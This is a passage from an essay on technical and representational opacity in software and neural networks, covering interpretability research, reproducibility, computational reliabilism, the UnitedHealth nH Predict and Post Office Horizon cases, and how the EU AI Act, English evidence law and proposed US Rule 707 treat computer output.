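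But people did discover what those models were using. Fingers are an unexpected sign of a fish, but they are a familiar concept. Sharkey and colleagues also mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. Researchers did not anticipate this method, but they understood it in retrospect. A network can therefore be readable even if it doesn't use the concepts people expected.

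Hill's argument also applies less to language models than to networks that learn from nature. In some models of word meaning, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". Hill finds this unsurprising, because people wrote the data and their concepts were already in it. By the same reasoning, we should expect many human concepts in a model trained on human text, and fewer in a network trained on light or particle collisions.

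### Duede on parts without meanings

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Eamon Duede sees no good reason to believe that the units and connection weights between a deep network's inputs and output correspond to individual aspects of the world. He accepts that the network as a whole represents something in the world, since its inputs and output can stand for real quantities, such as people's heights and weights and the points they score per game. He also accepts that activation patterns represent things in the functional sense, through the role they play in the network.

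He compares deep networks with a method for simulating fluids on a two-dimensional grid in discrete time steps. The simulation can reproduce the overall flow, but someone who took its parts literally would draw false conclusions about real fluids. In a linear regression, by contrast, nearly every term stands for something that people have observed.

One study that Duede criticizes examined a network that predicts how much energy is released or absorbed when a compound forms. The researchers found that the first layer grouped chemical elements by their position in the periodic table and that later layers seemed to respond to interactions between elements. They took this as a sign that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede replies that they assumed from the start that the layers contain such knowledge.

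He also argues from the fact that representations in these networks are distributed. If every unit helps to represent everything, changing one weight alters every unit's contribution, and repeating the training can do the same. The meaning of any single unit would then be arbitrary.

Researchers who work on superposition largely agree with Duede about single units, which is why they look for directions. The directions do not seem entirely arbitrary, because Elhage and colleagues cite several studies that found similar neurons in different networks. Still, as Duede argues more broadly, a group of numbers can serve a function inside a network without corresponding to anything outside it.

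If Hill or Duede is right, researchers' ignorance does not explain all of what looks like representational opacity. A researcher who can't label a feature may have failed to recognise its meaning, but the feature may also have no meaning in human terms, or the autoencoder may have split the network into the wrong features.

### What interventions can show

Interpretability researchers can reply that changing a feature often changes the model's behaviour in the way the feature's label predicts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Their graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered Sacramento.

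This is better evidence than the microprocessor study got by disabling transistors. If the two sets of numbers were meaningless, it would be a strange coincidence that exchanging them changed the model's answer from the capital of Texas to the capital of California.

An intervention can also correct a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a demonstration by the research lab Transluce in which a small Llama model claimed that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active neurons usually responded to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded, but remarked that fixing such a mistake in a five-line Python program would have been trivial.

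Some of the agreement between graphs and experiments is guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. The replacement model might also get the right output using different steps from the original model. For instance, its features can write directly to any later layer, so it might do in one step what the original does in several.

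A label can also pass these tests and still be incomplete. In another experiment on how a model knows that Michael Jordan played basketball, Ameisen and colleagues included in the "Michael Jordan" group a feature that was more active on the word "synergy". The label was good enough for that prompt but would mislead someone who relied on it elsewhere.

Duede could accept all these results, because they concern the functional sense of representation. Kieval similarly argues that probes and interventions can establish that a network uses information about some feature of the world, but that this need not give scientists a representation they can use to reason about the world themselves.

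How much this matters depends on what people want from interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By that standard, an engineer who can replace Austin with Sacramento understands something about the network, whatever philosophers decide about representation. A scientist who hopes to learn about nature from a network also needs to know what its features correspond to in the world. In the addition study, researchers could test each feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and they already knew how addition works. A biologist who found an unfamiliar feature in a network that predicts protein shapes could suppress it and see which predictions changed, but might still not know what in the protein it corresponded to.

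## Which remedies suit which kind of opacity, and what does the law assume?

People who depend on an opaque system can try to make it less opaque, or they can look for reasons to trust it that don't require understanding its internals. For example, a biologist who cannot say what a feature in a protein network corresponds to can still compare the network's predictions with measured proteins. If they nearly always match, she may have good reason to rely on the network.

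Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan applicant, who asks an expert to investigate the decision. The available remedy determines what the expert can learn.

| Remedy | What the expert can find out | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Publishing the source code** | The instructions that programmers wrote | Whether the bank ran that code; the rules of a trained model, which are in its weights |
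| **Reproducible builds** | Whether the program the bank installed came from the published code | Whether the code is right |
| **Logging** | What happened when the program handled this application | What the recorded quantities stand for |
| **Formal proof** | That the program meets its specification for every input | Whether the specification is what the bank should want |
| **Interpretability research** | What some of a trained model's internal states stand for | What the others stand for, if anything |
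| **Testing and track record** | How often the results have been right | Why they were right |

Source code, reproducible builds, logs and proofs such as seL4's reduce technical opacity. Interpretability research reduces representational opacity, but so far only in part. Testing reduces neither, but it can justify relying on a system that stays opaque.

### Checking what a computer ran

Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files, for example because the compiler stores the date. Developers who offer reproducible builds remove these differences. Anyone can then compile the published code and check that the result matches the distributed file bit for bit.

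If everybody used Thompson's altered compiler, it would pass this check. David A. Wheeler found a way to detect it with a second, unrelated compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's clean source code with the second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is unaltered and was built from its own source code, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler contains a hidden master password, the files will differ, unless the second compiler contains the same trick.

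*The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. Kroll considers reproducibility more useful and treats it as a design choice, even for programs that use randomness. Such programs usually calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value, so a developer who records that value can repeat the run. Kroll calls it malpractice not to make a system reproducible when it should be. He blames every failure of reproducibility on poor engineering, which is slightly too strong, because a cosmic ray can also change a result.

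### Computational reliabilism

In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, a theory of justified trust in computer simulations. They accepted that simulations are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, but argued that a scientist can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. People trust their eyesight on similar grounds without knowing how the retina works.

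The scientist needs evidence of reliability, and Durán and Formanek described four sources of it:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- comparisons that show whether different models lead to the same result
- the history of successes and failures with similar simulations
- the judgment of experts in the field

None of these requires anyone to follow every step, though it is easier to check a program whose operations are visible.

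One objection, which philosophers call the generality problem, is that a system has no single degree of reliability. Suppose a bank's model judges 9,800 employees and 200 self-employed people. It is right about 99.5% of the employees and 60% of the self-employed, so it is right in 9,751 + 120 = 9,871 cases, or 98.7% overall. A self-employed applicant could reasonably ask why the overall figure should count in her case. Narrower groups give more relevant figures but contain fewer past cases, and the theory does not determine which group to use.

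It is worse when nobody knows which differences between cases matter. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* mentions networks that use non-medical information in an image to classify it as cancer. For example, a hospital's cancer ward might have its own scanner, which prints a small mark in one corner of each image. A network that learned to rely on the mark would do very well on new images from that hospital and badly on images from elsewhere. If researchers could tell that one of the network's features represented the mark, they could predict this failure.

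### Is any system wholly inscrutable?

Kroll mainly argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. People build every system for a purpose and at some point decide it is good enough to use, and outsiders can examine how they reached that decision. He borrows two terms from logic, where an intensional definition gives a rule for belonging to a collection and an extensional one lists its members.

Intensional understanding of a system comes from its goals, its requirements and the alternatives its designers rejected. In aviation, engineers start from invariants, for example that the pilot's controls always move the plane's control surfaces. This might lead them to require several actuators for each surface, in case one fails. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and consequences. Kroll cites the news organisation ProPublica, which found, without needing the program's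 source code, that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

Kroll accepts that learned models are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism, but thinks this matters less than careful design and testing. He gives the example of a credit model that learns to use the quality of people's clothes, which may well correlate with income. He says reviewers should reject such a model because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy.

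The reviewers first have to find out that the model uses clothing. This is easy if "clothing" is an entry on a form, but if the model works from photographs, the reviewers may not know what its internal states respond to. They could edit the clothes in a photograph and see whether the score changes, but they would first have to think of testing clothing. Kroll shows that somebody can always be held responsible for using a system, but not that anybody can say what its internal states represent.

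He also says that information about design decisions is always available. Weizenbaum's large programs, whose history had disappeared with their programmers, suggest otherwise.

### What scientists can still control

Humphreys worried that opaque representations would push scientists out of the centre of science. Ratti replies that these representations are only one part of a machine learning project. People still define the problem, choose and clean the data, and decide what counts as good performance.

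One of his examples is a measure called F-beta, which combines two numbers. In a test for tumours, precision P is the share of the model's positive results that are correct, and recall R is the share of actual tumours that it finds. The formula is

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

and the researchers have to choose β. Suppose model A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, while model B has 0.6 and 0.9. With β = 1, both score 0.72. With β = 2, which gives more weight to recall, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.82. Researchers who think a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm would therefore choose B, and they can make that choice without reading a single weight.

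Ratti adds that opacity hinders some scientific goals but not others. Biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops need to know which biological entities and processes a model's parts correspond to, and he thinks this is impossible for the large models that perform best. Those who only want to sort tumours into molecular types can check the model's groups against clinical and laboratory measurements.

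But he also thinks that adopting machine learning may in turn lead biologists to put prediction and classification ahead of explanation, because those are what the models are good for. Humphreys could regard this as a version of his own worry, since the tool affects what the scientists are trying to do even though they remain in charge.

Trained models might also leave a smaller gap in understanding between experts and the public than conventional software does. Experts can read source code that most citizens cannot, but neither group can read a file of weights. The experts' remaining advantage is knowing how the developers collected the data, which type of model they chose and which inputs they gave it, and an organisation could explain this to the public more easily than it could explain thousands of lines of code.

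This argument is about fairness between groups, and making a system equally opaque to everyone doesn't make it less opaque. The gap is also probably wider than the argument suggests. The company that runs a model can test it on millions of cases, and interpretability researchers can now read some of what is in the weights, but a rejected borrower can do neither.

### Opacity as a choice

Cofone and Strandburg ask why organisations keep systems opaque. They describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has its own interests and better information. An example is a garage that advises a customer which repairs to pay for. When a public body or an insurer makes decisions with an algorithm, the public is in the customer's position.

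They argue that the organisation partly chooses how opaque its algorithm is, since a more explainable one often performs nearly as well. If it picks a complex model, it can still disclose the system's objectives, training data and errors. The claim about performance is more convincing for loan decisions than for tasks such as translation or writing code, where no explainable model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

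In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone applies the argument to nH Predict, a tool the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A news investigation found that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predictions. A Senate investigation found that the company's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it started using the tool. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed.

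If 10,000 patients had been refused, fewer than 20 would have appealed, and at most about 18 would have won. These appeals don't show how many of the other refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But they are a good reason to investigate, for instance by asking doctors to review a random sample of refusals. Cofone and Strandburg want regulators to treat error patterns similarly. If a system's mistakes fell mainly on one group, or mostly went in one direction, the organisation would have to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern.

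In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal policies, training materials and documents about its AI review board. None of this required anyone to interpret the model. The remedy suited the patients' main difficulty, which was that the company had kept information from them.

### Reconstructing failures

Schliesser is less confident that people can manage opacity from outside. Engineers learn much from failures by working backwards from the wreckage. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose, and investigators may reassemble a crashed plane. He argues that this method works less well when a language model was part of the process, because investigators may be able to show that the model's output contributed to a disaster, but not which prompts or internal states produced that output.

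Prompts and internal states need different remedies. An operator can log every prompt, along with the model version and settings, and engineers can make runs repeatable. Internal states are harder to interpret. Investigators know how to read the quantities a flight recorder stores, such as altitude and speed. A recorder for a language model could store every activation, but most of the numbers would have no known meaning. Better logging would therefore solve only the technical half of Schliesser's problem.

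Readers of his post disagreed about whether this is new. One thought relying on a language model was much like relying on a human expert. Another replied that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why officials made a decision, but no auditor can yet do this with a language model. A third suggested investigating odd behaviour with further test questions, or reading the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. That reasoning may be useful evidence, but Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that a model's explanation can be wrong.

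Engineers can also act without a complete explanation. Schliesser quotes George Smith, a philosopher and turbine specialist, who said that after an air crash, being unable to rule out a cause can be reason enough to guard against it. Developers could do the same with language models, though they would have far more possible causes to consider.

### The EU's definition of AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 depends on distinguishing AI from other software. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. An introductory passage adds that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The definition has applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems start later.

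This distinction depends mainly on where a system's rules came from. It is a fair rough guide to representational opacity, because people who write rules usually know what the variables are for. But the same passage also covers systems that draw conclusions from knowledge that human experts have encoded, and some of these are easy to read because every symbol may have a clear meaning.

The definition also leaves out some systems that are hard to follow. For example, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines place a chess program with a hand-made scoring formula outside the definition. If a tuning program adjusted one number in the formula, such as the bonus for a rook on an open file, the chess program might arguably fall within it, without becoming any harder to understand.

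The definition is a poor test for technical opacity. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs automatically, but such logs would be just as useful for a payroll program or a climate model. A British case shows that some conventional software badly needs them.

### Horizon and the English presumption

In 1999 the Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches, many of which were run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon reported that money was missing, the Post Office often prosecuted them. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office convicted more than 700 of them between 2000 and 2015. Flinders's *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* reports that Parliament set out to overturn about 900 convictions in 2024. The larger number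 probably includes cases brought by other prosecutors.

Horizon was conventional software, and its figures had a clear meaning. Suppose a branch receives £8,000 in cash and a bug makes the program record the delivery twice. The recorded balance is now £8,000 more than the branch has. The sub-postmaster understands what "shortfall: £8,000" means, but may have no way to find out which operations produced the figure. This is technical opacity without representational opacity, and secrecy made it worse. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office knew of bugs that sub-postmasters could not have noticed, and did not tell the people it prosecuted.

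The figures were hard to challenge because, since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer's records as evidence only if the party relying on them showed that the computer had been "operating properly" and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made them inaccurate. Parliament repealed section 69, a change the Post Office had argued for. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) traces the present rule to a 1997 report by the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform.

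The lawyer Paul Marshall, quoted in Solicitors Journal, blames the Law Commission for believing that operators cause most computer errors and can see most of them. This may be true of a word processor, but in an accounting system a false total looks like any other total. The presumption that computers work correctly therefore fails to account for technical opacity where it matters most. A defendant can rebut it only with evidence about the system, which the other side usually holds.

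The UK government instead attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no change to the presumption would stop people from misleading a court. That is right, but the presumption also meant that the Post Office did not have to show that Horizon worked. Having to show this would have given somebody a reason to look for bugs.

An older case suggests that bringing back section 69 would not be enough, because a requirement to show that a computer was operating properly is of little use if a court accepts a routine assurance. In the 1990s some branches used a program called Capture, and Flinders reports that forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that it had caused shortfalls for which the Post Office blamed its users. One of those users, Patricia Owen, was convicted of theft in 1998, while section 69 was still in force.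 Her family was still waiting for a decision on her appeal when Flinders wrote in 2026.

The old rule would also be a poor fit for trained models. Probable Futures, a group of academics, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because the police now use face recognition and other systems whose outputs are uncertain. A face recognition model can identify the wrong person even when the computer is working properly, so proof that the computer worked would not be enough.

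In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In September 2026 the ministry's page still listed it as a closed call for evidence, and the presumption appears to be unchanged.

### Rule 707

American judges have considered a rule with the opposite starting point, the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The existing Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid these requirements by presenting a computer's output without an expert, for instance through an employee who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the output itself.

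The version of proposed Rule 707 published in 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence", a term that applied equally to trained models and conventional software. It made an exception for "basic scientific instruments" (UIC Law Library, *Proposed New FRE 707*). Critics thought the wording far too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, it would cover any computer printout.

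In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) produced a new draft limited to "artificial intelligence". Under the draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party may overcome this with expert testimony on how the system was trained and validation studies showing a low error rate.

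This exception is close to computational reliabilism. Under the draft's notes, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, which also partly answers the generality problem. Other questions in the notes, such as which records the system keeps and whether someone can reproduce its output, concern technical opacity. The draft doesn't require anyone to say what a model's internal states stand for.

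The committee did not put the new draft out for comment, and the body above it also took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Experts at a hearing in October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

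The experts' difficulty is understandable, because the new draft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, and a simple rule that a programmer wrote for a bank fits this definition too. The AI Act regulates products and the other two laws concern evidence, but applying all three to the same systems shows how much they differ in which systems they cover.

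| System | EU definition of AI | English presumption | 2026 draft of Rule 707, if no expert testifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizon's accounts** | Outside | Presumed to work | Probably outside, because they record transactions |
| **A handwritten rule for refusing loans** | Outside | Presumed to work | Inside, on a literal reading |
| **A regression fitted to past loans** | Arguable | Presumed to work | Inside |
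| **A deep network that recognises faces** | Inside | Presumed to work | Inside |

Of the three definitions, only the EU's comes close to separating systems by representational opacity, and none separates them by technical opacity. Horizon, whose hidden errors led to innocent people being imprisoned, gets the least scrutiny under all three. A court could reduce the risk of such wrongful imprisonment, without deciding what counts as AI, by requiring any party that relies on a computer's output to hand over the system's logs and list of known faults.
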